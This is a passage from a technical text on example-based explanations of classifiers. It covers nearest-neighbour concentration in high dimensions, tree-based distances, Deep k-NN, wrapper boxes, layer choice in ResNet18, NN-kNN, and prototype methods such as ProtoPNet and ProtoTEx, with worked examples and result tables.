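The simplest case shows why this happens. Suppose every attribute is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two examples is then a sum of m independent terms, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The sum has mean m/6 and variance 7m/180, so the ratio in the theorem, with p = 2, is 1.4/m. For m = 784, as in MNIST, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be only about 4% of its mean, because large and small differences almost cancel out over this many terms.

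Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. They then tested colour histograms of about 13,500 real images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of the queries, at least half the images lay within three times the distance of the nearest neighbour. When they used the distance of the tenth-nearest neighbour instead, this was true of half the queries.

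If an explanation shows the five nearest neighbours and the next 500 images are almost as close, a little noise in the input could replace all five. The five shown are still the closest, but the reader would be wrong to treat them as a special group.

Having many attributes is not enough to meet the theorem's condition. In one of the simulations, Beyer and colleagues calculated every attribute from the same two random numbers. However many attributes they added, the distances behaved much as they do in one or two dimensions. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*. They showed that if the ratio does not shrink to zero, the gap between nearest and farthest does not vanish either, given a large enough sample. They also studied data in which hidden factors generate the attributes, with some noise added. Distances stay spread out if the number of attributes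 that carry those factors grows in proportion to the total, but bunch together if attributes that contain only noise increasingly outnumber them.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so they are far from independent. The stroke example shows a different problem. It has only 25 pixels, and its distances differ clearly but are in the wrong order.

Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the input falls inside one. Ideally, a classification dataset has one such cluster for each class. But Beyer and colleagues point out that the sensible answer is then the whole cluster, because singling out the nearest point within it soon becomes meaningless. A reader shown five cats as the nearest neighbours could trust that the input belongs with the cats, but should be wary of concluding that it is more similar to those five than to other cats.

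### What an embedding repairs and what it hides

A neural network trained to recognise digits has to give the stroke and the moved stroke the same class, and the 7 a different one. If training succeeds, embeddings from its later layers will tend to place the two strokes near each other and the 7 farther off. The network learns from the labels which differences to ignore, so nobody has to work out a rule for sliding, or any of the many other rules that photographs would need.

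Embeddings may also avoid the worst of the concentration problem, even though they often have hundreds of coordinates. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) note that search over embeddings works well in practice, although classical theory seems to rule this out. One likely reason is that embeddings vary in far fewer independent directions than they have coordinates. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports this for every text model it covers. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) estimates about 8 such directions for learned embeddings of ImageNetV2 photographs, even as the number of coordinates increases.

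This may not hold for a given model and dataset. The datasets in *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for nearest-neighbour search, differ widely in how clearly the nearest neighbours stand out, and image embeddings vary more than text embeddings. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance, which is still a good check. If the two are close, the neighbours may not be worth showing.

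An embedding hides the respect in which two examples are similar. A person can understand "both are vertical strokes" or "both have many black pixels in the same places", but learns little about what two photographs have in common from "their 512 coordinates are close". The neighbours may even change from one layer of the network to the next. Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned typical parts, can match two patches in which a person sees no likeness.

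The network may also have learned to judge similarity by a feature that nobody wanted it to use, much as the newsgroup classifier learned to rely on "Posting". If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the neighbours of a new cow photograph will be cows on grass, whether the network matched them by the animal or by the grass. These neighbours can't show which feature the network used, though testing it on a photograph of a cow on a beach might.

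Training an embedding on class labels pulls together the pictures that the network learns to put in the same class. In the last layers, two photographs may then be close mainly because the network scores both as "cat". The explanation "it is a cat because it resembles these cats" is then close to Goodman's remark that all a's are alike in being a's. It isn't completely circular, since people labelled the stored pictures and the neighbours can be dogs, but it tells us less about the new photograph than it appears to.

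### Replacing the distance with a tree

Fedele and colleagues try to make the respect readable by replacing the distance function with a decision tree. Their recommended version works like this:

1. Take a sample of the training set, usually about a fifth of it, and form pairs of instances.
2. Describe each pair by the attributes of both instances and the absolute difference in each attribute.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance for each pair.
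4. Train a decision tree to predict that distance from the description. Each leaf returns the average distance of the training pairs that reach it.
5. Run k-NN on the full training set, with the tree's output as the distance.

For two patients, a path through the tree might give the rule "if ages differ by at most 6 years and blood pressures differ by at most 10, the distance is 0.8". k-NN uses this distance to choose the neighbours, so the rule faithfully explains why a neighbour was close. The rule would not be faithful if k-NN used the Euclidean distance and the tree only approximated it afterwards.

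The tree can return only as many different distances as it has leaves, so a tree with 16 leaves gives every pair of instances one of 16 values. Fedele and colleagues consider this a limitation, but also close to how people talk, since we call things similar or very similar without using numbers. However, they recommend a depth of 16 levels, which allows up to 65,536 leaves. A person can follow one path of at most 16 tests but couldn't read a whole tree of that size.

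They tested the method on tables only. Nine small datasets had 150 to 569 rows and 4 to 100 attributes, and eleven larger ones had roughly 1,900 to 4,600 rows and 7 to 57 attributes. These are the average accuracies of k-NN with k = 5:

| Distance | Small datasets | Large datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| Tree of depth 16 | 84.2% | 67.7% |
| Tree of depth 8 | 79.9% | 60.8% |

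On the larger datasets, the deeper tree lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the shallower, more readable one by about 15. Fedele and colleagues call the loss modest, but that is a lot of accuracy to give up for an explanation. On the small datasets, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods, though a test on only nine datasets can easily miss a real difference. A different instance-based classifier, which first selects a few representative instances, did about as well with the tree as without it.

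Their worked example, a tumour from a breast-cancer dataset, suggests where accuracy is lost. With k = 3, the tree and the Euclidean distance each give three malignant neighbours, but only one record is in both lists. That record's distance from the new case is 1.90 under the tree and 8.90 under the Euclidean measure. Nearly all of the 8.90 comes from one attribute, "area error", which is 10.84 for the new case and 2.41 for the neighbour. The tree seems to have given this difference very little weight. Its rules are easy to follow, but they explain a different set of neighbours from the one ordinary k-NN would have chosen.

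A pairwise tree is most useful for the long table rows that were a problem for premise 3. If two patients have 300 attributes and the path between them tests only six, a screen can show just those six. Nobody yet knows whether people decide better with such rules, because Fedele and colleagues leave that experiment for later.

The method gives us very little for raw images. On the 5 × 5 grid, a rule would be about individual pixels, such as "the top left pixel is different". A tree that matched the pixel distance perfectly would also wrongly put the 7 closer than the moved stroke. If k-NN runs on embeddings, the rule would be something like "coordinate 37 differs by at most 0.2", which looks like a reason but means nothing to a reader. Fedele and colleagues plan to extend the method to images using readable attributes, and they acknowledge that there is little work on finding these.

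One could train the tree on concept scores, such as "red bill" or "striped", to predict the distance between embeddings, so that its rules would be in words. But the tree would miss any similarity that no concept covers, such as the sepia tint that LIME's patches couldn't express, and any errors in the scores would carry over into its rules. Alternatively, one could leave the embedding distance as it is and find out by experiment which similarities it reflects, for instance by removing the tint from a photograph and checking whether its neighbours change.

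## Nearest neighbours inside a neural network

Raw pixels are a poor basis for k-NN on photographs. *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* reports accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and airplanes. k-NN on pixels classified 34% of the test photographs correctly. k-NN on embeddings from a small neural network reached 65%, close to the network's own 69%.

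The embedding version works like this:

1. Train a neural network on the labelled training set in the usual way.
2. Choose a layer. Run every training instance through the network and store its embedding at that layer, along with its label.
3. Run the new input through the network up to the same layer.
4. Find the k stored embeddings closest to the new one.
5. Output the most common label among those k instances, and show the instances as the explanation.

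This gives us two classifiers that share the layers that compute the embedding. The original network passes the embedding through its remaining layers to get class scores, while the k-NN substitute compares it with the stored embeddings.

### Neighbours at every layer

The idea dates to at least 1999, when Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a network with a single hidden layer by finding the training cases it represents most similarly to a given case. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extended the search to every layer of a deep network. They wanted readable explanations, a better measure of certainty, and some protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

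Their method, DkNN, finds the k nearest training instances separately at each layer. For each candidate class j, it then counts the neighbours that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

Here Ω_λ is the list of the k neighbours' labels at layer λ. Papernot and McDaniel call α the nonconformity of x with class j. Here is an invented case with three layers and k = 5:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "cat" | Neighbours labelled "dog" |
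| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

The nonconformity is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for "cat" and 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 for "dog".

It is hard to say whether 3 mismatches out of 15 is a lot, so DkNN compares the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of labelled instances that the network did not train on. Suppose that 40 of 100 calibration photographs have at least 3 mismatches with their own correct class, and 2 have at least 12. "Cat" then gets a value of 0.40 and "dog" gets 0.02. DkNN predicts the class with the highest value and reports two numbers:

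- Credibility is the highest value, here 0.40. It measures how well the training data support the prediction.
- Confidence is 1 minus the second-highest value, here 0.98. It measures how clearly the data rule out the alternatives.

A photograph of a tractor might get 0.02 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The confidence would be 0.99, because "dog" has almost no support, but the user could see from the credibility of 0.02 that "cat" has almost none either.

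A class with fewer mismatches never gets a lower value than one with more, so unless there is a tie, DkNN predicts the class with the most neighbours across all layers. Its prediction is still a weighted sum of training labels. A photograph that is a neighbour at two of the three layers has a weight of 2/15.

Replacing the networks' own outputs with this vote hardly changed accuracy. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. But the vote used 75 neighbours at each layer, so a complete explanation for a three-layer network could contain 225 pictures.

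Credibility worked well as a warning. It averaged below 10% on distorted images and images from classes outside the training set, while the networks' own probabilities were between 20% and 50%. DkNN's protection against adversarial examples was weaker than it first appeared. *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin, 2019) showed that a stronger attack could reduce its accuracy from 98.83% to zero.

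### Neighbours that nobody could read

In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber applied DkNN to six text classification tasks, including classifying film reviews by sentiment. They used two kinds of network, one that reads a text word by word and one that scans it with small filters. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours among the training examples that made sense to a person on the two datasets they discuss, film reviews and SNLI. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

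Nearest neighbours can show how much each word matters to a prediction. The conformity score is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and a word's importance is how far that score falls when the word is deleted. In film-review sentences averaging 20.23 words, this method highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 when importance was measured by the fall in the network's own confidence.

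Another test used 66 positive sentences in which "terribly" comes before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive". Both methods ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. The confidence method gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, nearly always placing it among the most negative words. The conformity method's average was 7.9, which fits the word's meaning in these sentences much better.

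Here the training examples improved an attribute-based explanation without anyone reading the examples themselves. People could read the explanation because its attributes were words.

### Wrapper boxes

Su, Li and Lease, in *Wrapper Boxes*, had more success with later language models. They take a trained model's embeddings from the layer just before its output and give them to a simple classifier, which then makes the prediction. This classifier is the wrapper box. They tried three kinds:

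- k-NN with k = 5 and equal weights.
- A decision tree, which predicts by a vote among the training texts in the same leaf.
- L-means, which divides the training embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, and gives a new text the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre.

They tested these on ToxiGen, a set of 9,900 machine-written statements that people had rated for toxicity, and on e-SNLI, which uses the sentence pairs from SNLI. The models were BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, each fine-tuned for the task. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many percentage points each wrapper added or removed.

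| Dataset and model | Original accuracy | k-NN | Decision tree | L-means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen, BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

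k-NN never lost as much as one point, so on these tasks people can have an example-based classifier at almost no cost in accuracy. L-means did nearly as well in most cases, but it explains much less. The cluster for toxic statements in ToxiGen contains 1,800 training texts, and every input that falls in it has the same 1,800 texts as its full explanation.

Five long texts are a lot to read, so a designer may want to show fewer neighbours. Su and colleagues point out that showing only some of the neighbours used in the vote makes the explanation less faithful. The closest text can even have a different label from the prediction. For such cases they suggest showing the nearest texts whose majority label matches the prediction. This removes the apparent contradiction but can hide neighbours with other labels, which a reader would need to see to judge whether the vote was close.

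In the examples they inspected, the neighbours were usually on the same topic as the input or required the same kind of reasoning. Wallace and colleagues had found no such similarity on the same sentence pairs. Better embeddings may explain the difference. Both findings come from the researchers' own reading of examples, not from tests with users.

Su and colleagues also tried four larger language models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each) without fine-tuning them. The wrappers strongly outperformed these models, but the comparison favours the wrappers because they learned from thousands of labelled texts, while the models had only a prompt.

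Classifying directly from the embeddings could severely reduce accuracy, so Su and colleagues first trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted attributes) on them and gave its class scores to the wrappers. Two statements are then neighbours if the regression gives them similar scores, even if their subjects are unrelated, so those five neighbours may not share a topic.

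### Contesting a decision

Suppose a moderation system removes someone's post as toxic. If the system is a k-NN wrapper, the poster can ask which training texts were responsible and argue that some of them have the wrong label or don't belong in the training set. Su and colleagues measure how many texts would have to go before the decision changed. For k-NN, the procedure is:

1. Rank all training texts by their distance from the input.
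2. Remove the nearest text whose label matches the prediction.
3. Take the vote again among the k nearest texts that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction changes.

Suppose the nine nearest texts are, in order, T T T N T T N T N, where T is toxic and N is non-toxic. With k = 5, the vote is four to one for "toxic". Removing the first three Ts makes the nearest five N T T N T, so "toxic" still wins. Removing the next T makes them N T N T N, and the prediction changes to "non-toxic". Each removal brings the next text on the list into the vote, so the poster has to discredit all four toxic texts that voted in the original decision.

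Su and colleagues ran this kind of search on DeBERTa's embeddings. The medians below cover only the decisions that the search managed to change.

| Wrapper | ToxiGen: decisions changed | ToxiGen: median texts removed | e-SNLI: decisions changed | e-SNLI: median texts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-NN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| L-means | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

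The 100% for k-NN is guaranteed, because removing every text with the predicted label leaves only other labels to win. The median number of removals is more informative. It is 211 out of 6,980 training texts, which is small for an automatic search but large for a person contesting a decision. Most ToxiGen decisions have so many same-label texts nearby that disputing the five neighbours would not change the decision. Contesting a decision this way is more realistic when the vote is close.

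The search also keeps the embeddings fixed, although the language model learned them from all the training texts, including the removed ones. If the company retrained the model without the 211 texts, every embedding could change, and so could the neighbours. The search therefore shows how the wrapper's vote depends on the stored texts, but not how the whole system depends on its training data.

### Which layer to use

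DkNN uses every layer, while wrapper boxes use only the one just before the output. Dong and colleagues tested the layers one at a time in ResNet18, a widely used image network with 20 convolutional layers by their count. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained the network separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Then they ran k-NN on the embeddings from each layer, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

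For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the neighbours changed from layer to layer:

- In the earliest layers, the neighbours had similar colours and textures. Many were blue and white, but their shapes had little in common with the car's.
- In middle layers, such as 7, 9 and 14, they were mostly cars with a similar bonnet, similar headlights and visible tyres.
- In layers 18 to 20, the closest neighbours still resembled the car, but some of the others looked quite different and shared little more than having wheels and being land vehicles.

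The same network can therefore support three different explanations of one photograph. Someone who sees only the neighbours from the early layer might conclude that the car's colour decided its class, while those from the late layer suggest that only the type of object mattered. Both sets are the closest training pictures, because similarity is measured differently at each layer. The neighbours that look like the best matches, probably those from the middle layers, are not necessarily the most useful for explaining the network's output.

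The choice of layer also affected accuracy. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, k-NN did best with embeddings from middle layers and often beat ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, it matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours of the car included pictures from several other classes.

Dong and colleagues suggest that layer 15 generalises across classes. Another possible reason is the structure of ResNet18. At regular points, the network adds a layer's output to a signal that has skipped that layer, so the output alone may be a correction rather than a full description of the picture. If Dong and colleagues number the layers in the usual order, the network does this with layer 15 but not with layers 16 and 19. They didn't test this explanation.

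Changing k mattered much less than changing the layer. A larger k goes further down the same ranked list of neighbours, while a different layer produces a new list. If a layer separates the classes well, most of the first 20 pictures on the list have the same label, so k = 5 and k = 20 give the same majority label. A larger k doesn't help if the layer mixes the classes, because the additional neighbours have mixed labels too. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues recommend k = 10 as a compromise between accuracy and a short explanation.

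### Training the comparison itself

In all of these methods, the network learns its embeddings for its own classification task, and k-NN has to work with whatever it gets. NN-kNN, the model in *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor*, trains the embedding and the comparison together. Each stored instance i, called a case, has an activation between about 0 and 1:

a_i(x) = S(b_i − Σ_j u_ij δ_j(x, i))

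Here δ_j is the difference between x and case i in coordinate j, and u_ij is the weight of that coordinate for case i. Their weighted sum is the distance. The number b_i works as a radius. S is an S-shaped function that is close to 1 when the input is identical to the case and close to 0 when the distance exceeds the radius. The class scores are

f(x) = Σ_i v_i a_i(x) y_i

where v_i is a further weight for the case and y_i is its label. Training adjusts the weights and the radii, and can adjust the embedding as well. Unlike in k-NN, the number of cases that count isn't fixed. An input far from all of them activates almost none, whereas k-NN would still return its k neighbours.

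The coordinate weights can show in what respect two instances are alike if the coordinates are interpretable. The researchers made a dataset with two attributes, x and y, in which only x matters when x is below 100 and only y matters otherwise. NN-kNN learned one set of weights that ignores x and another that ignores y. It reached about 93% accuracy, compared with 67% for an ordinary network. With photographs or texts, the weights apply to embedding coordinates, so a reader can't use them to see in what respect two instances are alike.

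These are its accuracies on larger datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and SST contains sentences from film reviews, labelled with either five or two sentiment classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | k-NN on its embeddings | NN-kNN, trained with its embedding | NN-kNN on the network's fixed embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 64.7% | 68.8% | 58.5% |
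| SVHN | 87.5% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| SST, five classes | 37.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| SST, two classes | 77.6% | 78.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

NN-kNN is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network when it trains its own embedding. But so is plain k-NN, except on CIFAR-10, so the evidence that NN-kNN's extra machinery helps comes mostly from that dataset. On fixed embeddings of images, NN-kNN overfitted and did clearly worse than plain k-NN. The networks were small, and 69% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. The researchers used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may make the trained models look slightly better than they are.

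In NN-kNN, the activated cases produce the only prediction, so there is no separate original network to explain. A short list of these cases can still be misleading. The researchers give the example "I loved looking at this movie", which NN-kNN correctly classified as positive. They show the two most activated cases: "I loved this film", labelled "very positive", with an activation of 0.47, and another labelled "negative", with an activation of 0.17. Neither has the predicted label, so the cases that decided the result must be further down the list.

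To save computation, the researchers compared each input in these experiments with a sample of 500 cases rather than the whole training set, so a different sample could produce a different explanation for the same input. They haven't yet formally tested how well people understand these explanations.

### Which classifier do the neighbours explain?

Su and colleagues say that their neighbours explain the wrapper, not the original network, and that the two may make different predictions. Given the embeddings, the explanation of the wrapper is exact. To use the same neighbours to explain the network, we have to assume that the network reaches its output in a similar way to the wrapper.

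Similar accuracy is weak support for this assumption. Two classifiers that each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly could agree on every photograph, if they make the same 100 mistakes, or disagree on as many as 200, if they make mistakes on different photographs.

Su and colleagues don't report how often the wrappers and the networks disagree, but we can calculate a minimum for DeBERTa on ToxiGen from the precision and recall they report. These figures imply that the network classified 298 of the 940 test statements as toxic, 210 of them correctly, while the k-NN wrapper classified 257 as toxic, 194 of them correctly. The wrapper therefore missed 16 more toxic statements and wrongly flagged 25 fewer harmless ones, so the two must have disagreed on at least 41 statements, even though their accuracies differ by less than one point.

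A better test is to count how often the network and the neighbours' vote give the same prediction for the same input. If they disagree, the network cannot have reached its output through the vote, but it might have reached it another way even if they agree.

There is some reason to expect agreement if the embedding comes from the last layer before the class scores. In many networks, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. If h(x) is the embedding of x and w is the list of weights for a class, the scores of x and a training instance x_i satisfy

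|s(x) − s(x_i)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length. If two embeddings are very close, the network must give both instances nearly the same scores. This makes the neighbours relevant to the network, since they are instances that it handles almost identically. At earlier layers, the remaining layers can magnify a small difference, so the connection is looser.

But the inequality doesn't work in reverse, because instances with the same scores can be far apart. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the network outputs "cat" whenever the first is positive and ignores the second. A new photograph has the embedding (1, 5), and there are three training photographs:

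| Training photograph | Embedding | Label | Distance from the new photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 5) | cat | 1 |
| B | (1, −5) | cat | 10 |
| C | (−1, 5) | dog | 2 |

With k = 1, the neighbour is A, and both classifiers output "cat". Yet the network gives the new photograph the same score as it gives B, which is the farthest of the three. A is nearest largely because it shares the new photograph's second number, which has no effect on the network. If that number recorded grass in the background, a person comparing A with the new photograph might well conclude that the grass mattered.

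Without A, the nearest photograph would be C, so k-NN would output "dog" while the network still output "cat". Their earlier agreement depended on which photographs were stored.

High agreement over thousands of inputs is still useful. It means that the neighbours' vote predicts the network's output well, and disagreement on a new input is a sensible reason to have a person check it. But the vote can predict the output accurately without being based on the same information the network uses.

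Agreement also depends on which labels the neighbours are given. Papernot and McDaniel use the labels from the training set. Wallace and colleagues describe using the network's own predictions for the training instances instead, which should make the vote match the network more closely. The vote then includes the network's mistakes on its training data, which is useful for explaining the network but not for classifying correctly. If the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the choice makes little difference.

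The simplest solution is to act on the substitute's prediction, which loses little if the two are equally accurate. But this doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision the original network has already made. In that case, the neighbours are only a guess about the reason, and one has to test that guess on the original network, for example by removing the grass from the photograph and checking whether the output changes.

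## Prototypes: a few examples or parts that stand for a class

k-NN finds an input's neighbours only after the input arrives, and the next input usually has different ones. An algorithm chooses prototypes beforehand to stand for many instances, and the classifier compares every input with the same set.

People can therefore inspect prototypes in advance. A hospital could ask its doctors to review all of them and reject the bad ones before it uses the classifier on patients, which is impossible with neighbours. But each prototype has to stand for many inputs, so it will usually resemble any one of them less than that input's nearest neighbour does.

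### Covering a training set with a few instances

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, choose whole training instances as prototypes. They fix a radius ε and say that a prototype covers every training instance closer to it than ε. A good set of prototypes covers most instances of its own class and few of other classes, and it is small. Their objective puts these wishes into one sum:

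minimise Σ_i ξ_i + Σ_i η_i + λP

Here ξ_i is 1 if no prototype from training instance i's own class covers it, and 0 otherwise. η_i is the number of prototypes from other classes that cover it. P is the total number of prototypes, and λ is the penalty for adding one.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer an approximate method:

1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For each candidate, count the instances of its class that it would newly cover. Subtract the instances of other classes that it would cover, and subtract λ.
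3. Add the candidate with the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidate has a positive result.

Here is an invented case with seven instances on a line, ε = 1.5 and λ = 0.1:

| Position | Class | Own class covered | Other class covered | First result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
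| 7 | B | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |

The method first picks the instance at 2, which covers all three As on the left. It then picks the one at 8 and stops. Two prototypes stand for seven instances, but the B at 4 and the A at 6 remain uncovered. If we classify by the nearest prototype, both get the wrong class. Poché and colleagues call instances that the prototypes represent badly "criticisms". Showing some of them alongside the prototypes warns a reader where the summary fails.

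Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes. They used tangent distance, a measure that largely ignores the thickness and slant of a digit. The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 images of 1s, including itself, and four images of other digits. In their most accurate solution, the method kept only 7 of the 1,005 training images of 1s as prototypes, but 661 of the 731 images of 2s. These counts show that people write 1s much more uniformly than 2s.

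That solution had an error of 2.49% on the test digits, compared with 3.09% for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the whole training set. The comparison slightly favours the prototypes, since Bien and Tibshirani picked the radius that did best on the test digits. The solution contained 3,372 prototypes, almost half the training set, which is too many for a person to look through.

Most of those prototypes don't summarise other images, because after the first 458, the only uncovered image each new one covered was itself. With λ = 1/7,291, adding an isolated image still improves the sum by almost 1, so the method keeps adding them. A λ above 1 would prevent this, but the error fell as λ got smaller, so a designer who wants a set that people can read has to accept some loss of accuracy.

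Bien and Tibshirani prefer real instances as prototypes, although other choices, such as averages of many images, could have lowered the error. Averages are harder to interpret. Their averaged digits are blurred, and a mixture of hundreds of English words would mean little. They also distinguish their aim from that of older methods that shrink a training set to speed up k-NN. Those methods tend to keep instances near the boundary between classes, which help separate a 4 from a 9 but don't illustrate either well.

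### Matching parts of a photograph

Two photographs of the same species of bird can differ in pose, lighting and background, so a whole photograph may be a poor stand-in for the species. A prototype of its head can still match. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a neural network called ProtoPNet that classifies by comparing parts. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a photograph like this:

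1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each of 49 patches.
2. The network computes the squared distance between each prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length, and each of the 49 embeddings.
3. It takes the smallest distance for each prototype and converts it into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight that connects the prototype to a class, and adds up the results for each class.
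5. It converts the class scores into probabilities.

With d² as the squared distance, the similarity score is

g = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, the scores fall quickly as the distance grows:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A few very close matches can outweigh many loose ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to the score for the species.

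The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero. Otherwise the model could classify a bird partly by which birds it doesn't resemble, which is a less natural explanation.

The network learns which parts to use during training, without being told. Training rewards it for predicting the correct class, for having at least one patch of each training photograph close to a prototype of the photograph's own class, and for keeping the photograph's patches far from the prototypes of other classes. A patch of sky won't meet the last requirement if many species appear against the sky, so the prototypes should come to represent parts that distinguish a species. Some prototypes still represent background, but Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest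 to them often came from several classes, which makes it possible to detect and remove these prototypes automatically.

### Why each prototype becomes a real patch

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that can take any values, so there may be no picture with exactly that embedding. An earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues used a decoder, a second network that generates a picture from an embedding, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

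ProtoPNet avoids the problem by moving each prototype onto the embedding of the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same class. The network then compares the input with actual training patches, and a reader can look at the photographs they came from. Chen and colleagues call this step projection and prove that, under certain conditions, it doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart.

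The picture of the patch shows only approximately which pixels affect its embedding. To draw it, Chen and colleagues stretch the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. But convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring areas, so the embedding can also depend on pixels outside the rectangle. A reader who sees only a cropped beak may not realise that the colour of the throat contributed to the match.

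ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the convolutional layers. This was from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 higher than the accuracy of the same layers without prototypes. Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, and increased the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 6,000, or 30 for each species.

### Prototypes for texts

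*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to whole sentences. It classifies sentences from news articles by whether they contain propaganda. A language model, BART-large, turns each sentence into an embedding. The method then measures the embedding's distance to 20 prototype tensors, which are arrays of numbers the same size as the embedding, and calculates the class from a weighted sum of the distances.

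Each tensor encodes a cluster of training sentences. Two terms in the training objective produce the clusters:

L₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − x_i‖²

L₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − p_j‖²

Here p_j is one of the m prototypes and x_i is the embedding of one of the n training sentences. L₁ is small when every prototype has a training sentence nearby, and L₂ is small when every training sentence has a prototype nearby.

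Unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoTEx doesn't move its prototypes onto real instances. Each prototype is a tensor that may lie in the middle of its cluster and correspond to no actual sentence. To interpret a prototype, Das and colleagues rank the training sentences by their distance from it and show the closest. For a new sentence, they find the prototypes that most influenced the prediction and represent each by its nearest training sentence.

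One of Das and colleagues' inputs describes a scandal that "set off a feeding frenzy". One sentence shown with it calls an investigation a "witch hunt", a similarly loaded phrase. Another asks whether the FBI thinks people won't speculate about what happened. Its connection with the input is much harder to see, and their dataset labels it as casting doubt, which is a different technique.

Das and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design because the prediction depends entirely on the prototypes. This is true of the prototype tensors, but the sentences that illustrate them are only the closest available and may not be very close. Giving the distance next to each sentence would at least show how good an illustration it is.

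"Not propaganda" is a hard class to illustrate because its sentences are grouped by what they lack. Das and colleagues gave the class a single negative prototype and trained it separately from the other 19 prototypes. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score falls when the classifier misses members of the class or wrongly includes others.

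| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| BART-large | 0.75 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.75 |
| ProtoTEx without rescaled distances | 0.69 |
| k-NN on BART-large | 0.67 |
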